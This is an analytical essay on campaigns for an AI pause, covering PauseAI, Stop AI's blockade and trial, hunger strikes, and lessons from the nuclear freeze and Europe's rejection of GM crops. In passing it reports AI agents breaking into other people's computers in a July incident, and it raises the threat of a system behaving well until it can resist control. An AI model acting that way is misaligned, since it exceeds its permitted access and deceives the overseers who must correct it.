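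PauseAI UK at least gave frightened people a group to join in September. Most of those who signed up didn't march in November, perhaps because the group had too few organisers to follow up with them, or because they never wanted to do more than sign up. If the first explanation is right, a bigger group could have achieved far more with the same opportunity. Researchers could test this by comparing the response to the September warnings in countries with and without active PauseAI groups. Fukushima allows a similar comparison for nuclear power.

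New groups are still forming. In November the researcher Katja Grace proposed Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise", for instance by ringing bells across a city every evening (Grace 2026, in *Memo*). She hopes that a single simple statement will keep the group from drifting. If Firebell grew quickly after the next shock, that would be evidence for the sceptics.

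Da Rui and Fournes themselves say that an international moratorium on human cloning needed no strong constituency. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it. That seems right, though it is a stronger reason to build a large movement than to build it in any particular way.

### Whether to want an accident

If a pause needs a shock, preventing small accidents might make a large one more likely. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that safety work could increase extinction risk in this way, because people may not support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm. They suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win a ban.

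In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let an accident happen in the hope that it leads to a ban. Doing so would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come and might not be needed. Campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will also have little credibility when they demand action afterwards.

An estimate of lives saved is a very poor reason to let people die in an accident, because nobody can know beforehand whether the accident would make a worldwide ban more or less likely. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people but raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and the ban would cut the risk of extinction by five points. With 8 billion people alive, the expected saving is 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.05, or 4 million lives. But if governments responded to the accident by racing harder, and the chance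 of a ban fell by one point instead, the expected loss would be 4 million lives.

Campaigners who tried to prevent the July break-in did nothing wrong by citing it afterward, as long as they described it accurately. They can be glad that it alerted people to the danger without being glad that it happened. But a safety researcher who left a dangerous flaw unfixed for political effect would be responsible for some of the harm it caused.

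The events of 2026 also weaken the case for allowing accidents, because a resignation and a few posts drew the most attention, without anyone dying. Rules that make companies report incidents and near misses could provide more such warnings while engineers keep trying to prevent harm.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger over job losses, which companies would find harder to dismiss as a technical glitch. They think unions could then demand a ban across many countries. But their plan might mean speeding up automation at first, or opposing measures that soften its effects, so that workers feel the harm. They admit that this is ethically dubious and could feed authoritarian politics. Some of the plan's supporters would have to hasten job losses while others organised the victims, and the plan would probably collapse if the victims found out. Irreplaceable can organise workers who already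 feel threatened without doing any of that.

### The wrong law, or no warning

An event opens the way for whatever proposal is ready, which may not be a good one. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. In a 2019 working paper on Germany's nuclear exit, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal had replaced much of the lost nuclear power and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

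Some responses to the July break-in address hacking more than extinction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. At the September hearing, Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage their systems cause. That could make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is a much weaker deterrent against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

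A ban could also be misdirected. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argued that the Sanders–Casar bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. This is a serious objection to a purely American ban, though the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements. The senators at Hawley's hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, and another frightening incident could easily harden both sides' positions.

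The biggest problem with this strategy is that there may be no useful warning. A small accident can look like a fixable fault, while a very large one may leave nobody able to respond. Sterri and Skjelbred also note that a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist control. The July agents were easier to catch because they left messages that investigators could read, yet OpenAI still took nearly two weeks to notice. A movement that waits for a disaster before seeking limits on AI could therefore wait too long.

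Another risk is that people get used to frequent minor incidents. But warnings can also build opposition over time. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned many people in West Germany against nuclear power, though it didn't end its use there. These people or their children were voters when the Fukushima disaster happened 25 years later. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a decade think they have less time than that for opposition to build.

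## Two precedents: the nuclear freeze and genetically modified crops

Opposition to a technology can build much faster than it did in West Germany. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Just over two years later, about a million people rallied for it in New York, but the campaign never got its freeze. In Europe, governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops only three years after a food scare in 1996, and the campaigners against these crops got most of what they wanted with small protests. AI campaigners look to both movements for lessons.

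### From four pages to a million people

Forsberg first had to persuade other peace activists. Several large groups already wanted a moratorium on nuclear weapons, but only for the United States. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them in a December 1979 speech that most Americans would agree with them completely if they also asked the Soviet Union to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" therefore asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

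President Lyndon Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed another in 1979, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. But Forsberg's version was easy to explain to people who knew little about missiles, and it was hard to dismiss as surrender because it applied to both sides.

She and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", before taking the issue into elections. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped collect more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Lovely (2026) reports in *Freeze AI!*, an essay in The Nation, that 59% of voters backed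 it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried the same day.

Lovely rightly takes this as a sign of bipartisan appeal, but it was also an early sign of the campaign's main weakness. Reagan was a longtime critic of arms control, and many people probably voted for both him and the freeze. They agreed with Forsberg, but not strongly enough to choose a president on that issue.

After Reagan took office, his own officials did much to persuade people to support the movement. One of them said the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, a third of Americans thought the administration's policies were making nuclear war more likely, and 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had never heard of the campaign.

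The campaign gave these worried people a way to act on their worry. That month 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and on 12 June the crowd filled Central Park. In the autumn about a third of American voters had the question on their ballots, across ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The freeze won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities.

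The California vote was close, at 52% to 48%. The campaign there spent about $2 million on adverts, but one activist complained that it had failed to build a local network "that can generate 100 letters at a moment's notice". The complaint matches Hahrie Han's distinction between mobilising and organising, and the lack of organising may help explain why the movement faded so quickly after its victories.

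Churches had already done much of the organising. Lovely, drawing on Maar's later book about the freeze movement, treats religious groups as its most important backers. These groups could reach Reagan's voters. A Gallup poll that Maar cites found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one, even though Jerry Falwell, the best-known evangelical on the right, campaigned against it. The Catholic bishops also endorsed a freeze. The movement against AI extinction risk has no comparable backers yet.

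### What the White House feared

At the next step, the movement mostly forced officials to respond rather than persuading them. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw the campaign as a threat to the funding of new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane chaired a group drawn from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to campaign against the movement. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start it, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

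Maar's research in the Reagan Library shows that aides considered their response carefully. On 16 April 1982 one of them, Red Cavaney, warned that the campaign was gaining momentum and advised against deriding people whose beliefs might have moral roots. The next day Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." His conciliatory tone was consistent with Cavaney's advice, though the memo can hardly have prompted the speech overnight. Another aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" itself to co-opt part of the movement.

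Reagan's aides also looked for ways to split the freeze movement. Catholics had preferred Reagan to Jimmy Carter by only 47% to 46%, so the bishops worried the White House. An anonymous memo from December 1982 recommended drawing Catholics' attention away from the freeze by talking about abortion, on which Reagan and the bishops agreed. A broad AI coalition could be split the same way, because its members disagree about almost everything else.

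Support for a freeze grew in the House of Representatives partly because some opponents lost their seats, rather than because they changed their minds or gave in to pressure. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. The Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and a new version passed by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

But the resolution wasn't binding, and it left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within about a week Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Members of Congress could therefore satisfy supporters of a freeze and still vote for the weapons. That autumn the Republican-controlled Senate rejected even the resolution.

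By then Reagan had offered voters an alternative. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him months earlier, partly as an answer to the freeze campaign. The shield didn't exist, but voters frightened of nuclear war could now support Reagan's way of preventing it. AI companies could make a similar offer by promising technical safeguards that nobody has yet shown to work on superintelligence.

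In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow look less attractive. The freeze movement was already organised when this shock came, but the shock helped its opponents. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, failed to make it a defining issue, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. News coverage had already declined, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

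### Whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

Forsberg's supporters can still make a good case that they changed history. Wittner argues that Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, turned towards arms control under enormous political pressure. The University of Notre Dame (2025) published the broader claim that protest and organised advocacy usually brought about progress on limiting nuclear arms. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises Wittner's evidence as partly a correlation, in which governments did more when the movement was strongest.

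That correlation could be misleading, because an arms race that frightens the public may also frighten governments into acting at the same time. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) statistically analyzed American decisions during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms control, even after accounting for several other factors. That is better evidence, though there were only a few waves of protest to study.

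Jeffrey Knopf, who took part in the freeze campaign, makes a narrower claim than Wittner. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he says the administration wanted to finish modernising its nuclear weapons before talking to the Soviet Union, but pressure from the campaign made it start talks earlier and speed up work on its own proposals. Once serious negotiations began, he says, protesters had little influence on what the two sides discussed. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) is consistent with this, arguing that after the public backlash, Reagan's team recast the idea of "strategic stability" to justify its policies, and that both governments used arms control to advance competing aims.

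Some of the credit for the early talks belongs to European voters, not American protesters. The Europeans didn't want new American missiles and were putting pressure on their governments. Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted talks partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in Europe, according to the History News Network. Reagan committed to talks on those missiles in May 1981, a year before the New York rally.

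Some historians think Reagan needed little pressure to change his nuclear policy. Paul Lettow portrays him as someone who had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer places the change in late 1983 and early 1984, after several alarming events, including a NATO exercise that the Soviet Union may have mistaken for preparations for war. Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". If the film changed his policy, it did so by persuading him, but that persuasion came from a film rather than a mass movement.

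In autumn 1983, Reagan made a remark to his secretary of state, George Shultz, that supports both sides. He said that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The condition he set refers to political pressure. But pressure from the freeze campaign doesn't fully explain why he considered eliminating the weapons, because the campaign proposed only a halt, with reductions to come later. The movement probably gave him a reason to act on something he already half believed.

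Defenders of Reagan's original policy credit military pressure. In 1981 he offered not to deploy new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. NATO began deploying in late 1983 despite huge protests, and in 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating the whole class of missile on both sides. A freeze in 1982 would have left hundreds of Soviet missiles in place, which is a serious point against the freeze as a policy.

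It is less convincing as an explanation of the treaty. When NATO's missiles arrived, the Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, and the large concessions followed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power that March. He faced much the same missiles as his predecessors but drew different conclusions. Military pressure may have helped him argue at home for a deal, but it hadn't been enough to produce one before he took power.

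Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and Wittner calls him a convert to the movement. He met its leaders and unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a time. But he also had good reason to flatter his Western admirers, and the Soviet economy couldn't support the arms race. Most likely, protesters brought the talks forward and softened Reagan's language, while Gorbachev did more than anyone to make the treaties possible.

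Wittner goes too far in saying that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The United States carried out more than a hundred further nuclear tests after the House vote of 1983, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. One part of Forsberg's proposal did become American law in 1992, when Congress suspended nuclear testing through an amendment co-written by Hatfield, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the Senate ten years before.

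### The argument over using the freeze as a model

Lovely's September 2026 essay recommends the freeze as a model for people who want to stop AI companies from replacing humans. He thinks Forsberg succeeded because her demand was simple, ambitious and bilateral, and because it let ordinary people into a debate that experts had dominated. The coalition included retired admirals, trade unions and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget.

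Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* in National Review, is much more critical. He was responding in December to a report by the news site Semafor about a new anti-AI campaign. He calls those seeking an AI freeze the technology's "most dogmatic opponents" and cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

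Lovely and Rothman are partly judging different things. A movement can be very good at gathering support for a bad policy, so Krauthammer could be right about the policy even if the organising that drew the crowds in New York succeeded.

The strategic objection to the nuclear freeze was that it would reward the side that was ahead. Reagan said a freeze would leave the United States open to nuclear blackmail and remove any incentive for the Soviet Union to negotiate seriously. Forsberg replied in effect that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. With AI, China would have reason to make the same objection, because a freeze that both countries obeyed would preserve an American lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are perhaps 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

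That defence works only for a freeze that covers both countries, as PauseAI's demand does. Irreplaceable uses the word "freeze" and invokes the Central Park rally, but its campaign centres on American legislation, which is closer to the unilateral moratorium that Forsberg talked her fellow activists out of. The Sanders–Casar bill would at least direct the government to seek an international ban. A campaign that wants to repeat Forsberg's success with conservative voters should probably include the word "both" in its slogan.

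Irreplaceable's timetable also resembles Forsberg's. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to build a base in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 elections and pass legislation in 2029. Forsberg's plan also culminated in a presidential election year, and failed at that stage. By the time Americans voted in 1984, politicians had learned to praise the freeze without delivering it, and Reagan was talking like a peacemaker. Irreplaceable should expect candidates in 2028 to be just as good at sounding supportive of AI safety.

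### How Europe turned against modified crops

Genetically modifying a crop means inserting or altering its genes directly, for example so that it survives a weedkiller. Activists spent the 1980s trying to persuade European policymakers that this was dangerous, with little success. Charlie Harrison reconstructs what happened next in *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of what AI protesters could learn from the campaign.

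In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of GM crops reached Europe at about the same time. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Together, mad cow disease and Dolly made people doubt the food industry and the officials overseeing it, although neither had anything to do with GM food.

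Opposition to GM food rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Harrison thinks the hostile tone of news coverage mattered more than the amount. Opposition hadn't been inevitable. From 1996 two British supermarket chains stocked a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which sold well because it was cheaper. But most GM crops benefited farmers and gave shoppers almost nothing.

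That made supermarkets easy to force. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets outside stores and campaigned in the press. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains and manufacturers followed by spring 1999. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was tiny, since a supermarket could buy ordinary soya instead. A chain that held out risked losing customers to a rival that advertised itself as GM-free. Iceland may have acted from conviction, because its chairman opposed GM food, but its competitors didn't need to share his opinion to follow.

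Activists also raised developers' costs. They destroyed GM crops in fields, often in secret, so that trials would need expensive security. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would buy.

Governments had begun to act before the supermarkets did. From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Green parties were in government in several countries, and some Christian Democrats were sympathetic, so campaigners had allies who already believed them and who now had public support. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals, and together they had enough votes to do so. Even if the European Commission still believed the crops were safe, it couldn't get new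 ones approved.

The result was a de facto moratorium, in which approvals of new GM crops stopped although no law banned them. Harrison dates it from 1999 to 2002, but the EU did not approve another GM food, a type of sweetcorn, until May 2004, after the United States and others had complained to the World Trade Organization. By then the European market had disappeared. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

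The European ban was less complete than those figures suggest, because it limited growing GM crops much more than using them. Europe still imports huge quantities of GM soya to feed its animals. Likewise, a country could forbid companies to train frontier AI models at home while its businesses went on using foreign ones, but this would do very little to reduce extinction risk.

American campaigners achieved much less. The United States had no mad cow scare in the 1990s, and its regulators treated GM food much like other food. Campaigners also had fewer places to apply pressure. Five European governments could block approvals for the whole EU, whereas an American state could do little about federal approvals. Harrison cites a study of lobbying in which companies got their way 89% of the time in the United States and citizens' groups did 40% of the time, while both succeeded about 60% of the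 time in Europe.

American opponents of GM crops could still win when a powerful buyer objected. McDonald's told its suppliers to avoid GM potatoes, and Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, stopped selling them in 2001. Monsanto also shelved its GM wheat in 2004, partly because American farmers feared losing customers abroad. European refusal therefore changed what Americans planted, but only for crops whose growers needed European or other reluctant buyers.

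### Harrison's lessons for AI protesters

Harrison asked whether protests could cause a temporary American pause on AI within about five years. He spent 70–80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six expert historians, and then spent another ten hours on research about social movements. He is fairly confident about the history and less confident about its lessons. He discloses that he had joined several AI protests. A companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), covers other technologies but is based on only two to four hours of research for each case.

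Harrison's most encouraging finding for PauseAI is that small protests can work. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's headquarters, others stripped naked at the World Food Summit, and both protests got wide coverage. Harrison found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. He compares these stunts to a small protest in May 2023, when Sam Altman spoke at University College London. The BBC, Time and others reported it, partly because Altman had met the prime minister the day before and reporters wanted a story about AI.

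The protests against genetically modified crops were small, but Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were large organizations with paid staff, decades of experience and a great many members, all of which PauseAI lacks. They also needed only a supermarket to change its supplier. The million people in Central Park were asking two superpowers to stop an arms race, which is much closer to asking for a worldwide AI pause.

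The main obstacle Harrison found was a lack of political allies, which he thought outweighed all his reasons for optimism. He cites a survey of experts on protest in which 67% said a sympathetic government was at least quite important for success. In 2023 no party in power supported a pause. He also noticed that politicians who take AI's dangers seriously may be keener to build it before China does.

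AI campaigners now have more allies, including Sanders, Casar and the British parliamentarians who want superintelligence banned. But none of these allies runs a government, whereas the GM campaigners' allies included ministers.

He doubted that corporate campaigns could halt AI development but was more hopeful that they could lead companies to adopt safety policies. He gave three reasons why boycotts wouldn't stop it: companies weren't building models for short-term profit, AI is in too many products to avoid, and many models are free. The first reason has weakened as AI companies have come to depend on paying customers, but the other two still hold. He cited two smaller wins: YouTube's change to its recommendations in 2019, and Google's decision in 2018 to let its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon lapse after 3,000 employees had protested.

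One of his reasons for optimism no longer holds. He judged that biotech companies had lobbied harder in the 1990s than AI companies did in 2023. Biotech firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, while super PACs focused on AI, on both sides, spent $79 million on federal races in 2026 alone.

Harrison also advised protesters to talk about injustice instead of probabilities. Anti-GM campaigners had a villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", while AI protesters carried signs about a 10% chance of extinction and blamed an arms race that nobody in particular had started. He suggested pointing out that a few company heads were deciding for everybody, as Jacob Coxon does when he says companies are "gambling with our lives".

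Harrison himself acknowledges that the comparison may not hold, because GM crops mattered little to rivalry between states. Europe could refuse them without fearing that American use of them would threaten its security. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* adds that no industry in these precedents could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that AI looks to policymakers more like the railways. The commenter thinks AI could come to look like CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but only if there is a clear scientific consensus about the danger.

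### Winning against the evidence

The scientific consensus was against the opponents of GM crops. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. A commenter on Harrison's study objected that he had left this out, and said nearly everyone with technical knowledge considered Europe's over-regulation a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated and that he should perhaps have said so.

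The mistake probably did harm. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. Campaigners also opposed Golden Rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a cause of blindness and death in poor children. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade because the rice was delayed. But they assumed it was ready in 2002, and technical problems also held it back, so the campaigners were responsible for only part of that loss.

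This precedent should trouble anyone who wants to force a decision. The supermarkets were responding to customers' fears, so they would have dropped GM ingredients whether or not the crops were dangerous. The same methods could stop a harmless AI system, or fail to stop a dangerous one that frightened nobody.

Harrison answers that AI protesters, unlike the opponents of genetically modified crops, include many researchers from the field they are protesting against. He thinks a better comparison is with the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned the public about it. The difference is real, since biotechnologists didn't march against Monsanto. But AI researchers disagree with one another about extinction, so their presence on a march shows that the worry is respectable without showing that it is correct.

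The two precedents also differ from AI in how much time campaigners had. Europeans who turned against GM crops in 1999 could still stop most of the crops because farmers had barely begun planting them. Forsberg's movement could lose in 1984 and still see part of its programme enacted in 1992 because the war it feared hadn't happened in the meantime, but AI campaigners may not get a second attempt.

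| | Nuclear weapons, 1980s | GM crops in Europe, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | High: Hiroshima, then films and books about a new war | Low: no proven harm to eaters, but fear carried over from mad cow disease | Mixed: people can see hacking and data centres, but not extinction |
| Number of producers | Two states held almost all the warheads | Three firms had about half the seed market | A few companies at the frontier, with others months behind |
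| Profits at stake | Arms contracts, which governments controlled | $2.3 billion in worldwide seed sales in 1999 | $25 billion in annualised revenue at OpenAI alone by March 2026 |
| Rival states | The Soviet Union had to agree | Europe could refuse alone | The United States and China each fear the other's lead |
| Time available | Twelve years from Forsberg's proposal to the halt in American tests | Three years from food scare to moratorium | Unknown; Irreplaceable wants binding rules by January 2030 |

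## Disruptive protest, backlash and violence

The campaigners who kept GM crops out of Europe destroyed plants and occupied offices, and a few AI activists have also decided that lawful marches aren't enough. PauseAI US forbids its volunteers to break the law, so Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to blockade AI companies, founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said of the split in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), "I kicked them out."

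### The blockade of OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*. It was a Saturday, so the blockade probably kept few people from work. Even on a weekday it would have done OpenAI little harm, because its models train in distant data centres that keep running when staff can't get into the office.

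Stop AI hoped to gain more from the trial, which it said would be the first time ordinary jurors considered the threat of extinction from AI. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the group consists mostly of people who once shared a house in West Oakland. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre, which made national headlines. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness.

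In June 2026 the jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a former college professor in her late sixties, on all four misdemeanour charges. The judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, though her lawyer expected her to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". But the jurors only had to decide whether she had broken the law, and some may have shared her fears.

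International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) both called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. But Reichstadter had already been in county jail the previous December, after allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, so she was at most the first jailed after a conviction.

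The publicity doesn't seem to have made Stop AI much bigger. About 20 people came when the group announced the sentence outside City Hall. Kaufmyn said the group was turning from company executives to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". San Francisco's supervisors could make it harder for OpenAI to operate in the city, but they can't stop a training run in another state.

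Others have since tried similar tactics. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). OpenAI made no known concession after any of these protests.

### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

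Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet fasted alongside him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter, only that DeepMind agree to halt development if the other companies did the same.

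Trazzi ended his fast after about a week, by which time he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) reported that the other two were still fasting in mid-September. Reichstadter had then fasted for nearly two weeks, Anthropic hadn't responded publicly, and Amodei hadn't agreed to meet him.

A hunger strike doesn't reduce a company's sales or staff, so it has to work through sympathy or publicity. A sceptic in the discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought Reichstadter had no chance of coercing Anthropic and would probably attract attention only from people who already agreed with him. The sceptic was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about the press, since The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News all covered the strikes. The three hunger strikers got more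 coverage than they could have by holding signs for a fortnight, but there is no evidence that it changed public opinion.

Trazzi later got something close to what he had asked for. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In July he called for government oversight and, if testing uncovered major risks, possibly a coordinated slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

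The evidence that the hunger strike prompted Hassabis's reply is weak. He said in the same answer that he had always hoped companies would collaborate as they got close to human-level AI, so he might have given the same reply a year earlier. He also spoke only for himself and didn't commit DeepMind to anything. But Trazzi chose a sensible demand, because a company head could grant it while giving up almost nothing.

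### Unpopular protesters and popular causes

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on how people react to disruptive protest. Participants learned about protests that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion.

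In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral and to feel that the protesters were unlike them. The dilemma is that the tactics most likely to get a movement noticed are also likely to make people dislike it.

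In a 2022 paper, Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson also found that a movement's radical flank, the part whose tactics or demands are more extreme than the rest, can increase support for its moderate groups. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. People supported the moderate group more when they could compare it with a group that used radical tactics. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

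These results are compatible because disliking a radical group can make a person think better of a moderate one. But both sets of experiments measured opinions minutes after people read something they might never have noticed in ordinary life.

A more realistic test came in November 2022, when members of the campaign group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic over several days on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The researchers found no clear change in support for climate policies.

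The rise is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests. The annual UN climate conference, held at the same time, could also have made people more favourable to environmental groups. The survey is therefore better evidence that the protests didn't seriously damage the cause than that they helped it.

### Four different results

Much of the disagreement about disruptive protest comes from treating four outcomes as one: how much attention the issue gets, what people think of the protesters, how many people support the cause, and what the government does. Just Stop Oil drew a lot of attention to its issue, and most Britons had heard of the group, but by 2023 nearly two-thirds told YouGov they had an unfavourable view of it. Support for the cause hardly changed.

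Just Stop Oil's effect on policy is disputed. Labour promised in 2023 to end new oil and gas licences, as the group demanded, and won power in 2024. The following year Just Stop Oil declared victory and ended its street protests. But Labour had its own reasons for the policy, including the wishes of its members. The campaign more clearly contributed to stricter protest laws. Parliament created new protest offences in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sent five activists to prison for planning the M25 protests. Their sentences of four or five years were far longer than Kaufmyn's two weeks, although an appeal court later shortened them.

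Scholars still go back to William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) for evidence on policy outcomes across many campaigns. Gamson sampled 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties. He asked whether each group's opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether its members had gained what they wanted. Members gained what they wanted in 26 of the 53 groups.

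Gamson concluded that unruly groups, which used strikes and other coercive tactics, did better than average. That supports forcing a decision over persuading, but the groups' goals seem to have mattered more. Of the 16 groups that sought to displace their opponents, only one won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. When the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980, he found that tactics and organisation made little difference once he accounted for whether a group sought to displace its opponents.

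This is discouraging for Stop AI. A permanent ban on frontier AI would end the work the companies exist to do, although it wouldn't quite displace them, since they could sell other things. They are likely to fight it about as hard as Gamson's targets fought groups that wanted to displace them. A demand for outside testing is much more like the demands that succeeded. But Gamson's groups are all at least 80 years old, and 53 groups is a small sample for separating the effects of goals, tactics and timing.

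### Why AI may be different

By 2022 nearly everyone in Britain had an opinion about climate change, so a few days of traffic jams were unlikely to change their minds. Far fewer people have a settled view about extinction from AI. Disruption over AI might therefore do more good, by introducing people to the issue, or more harm, by making a blockade the first thing they associate with it. None of the studies shows which effect would be larger.

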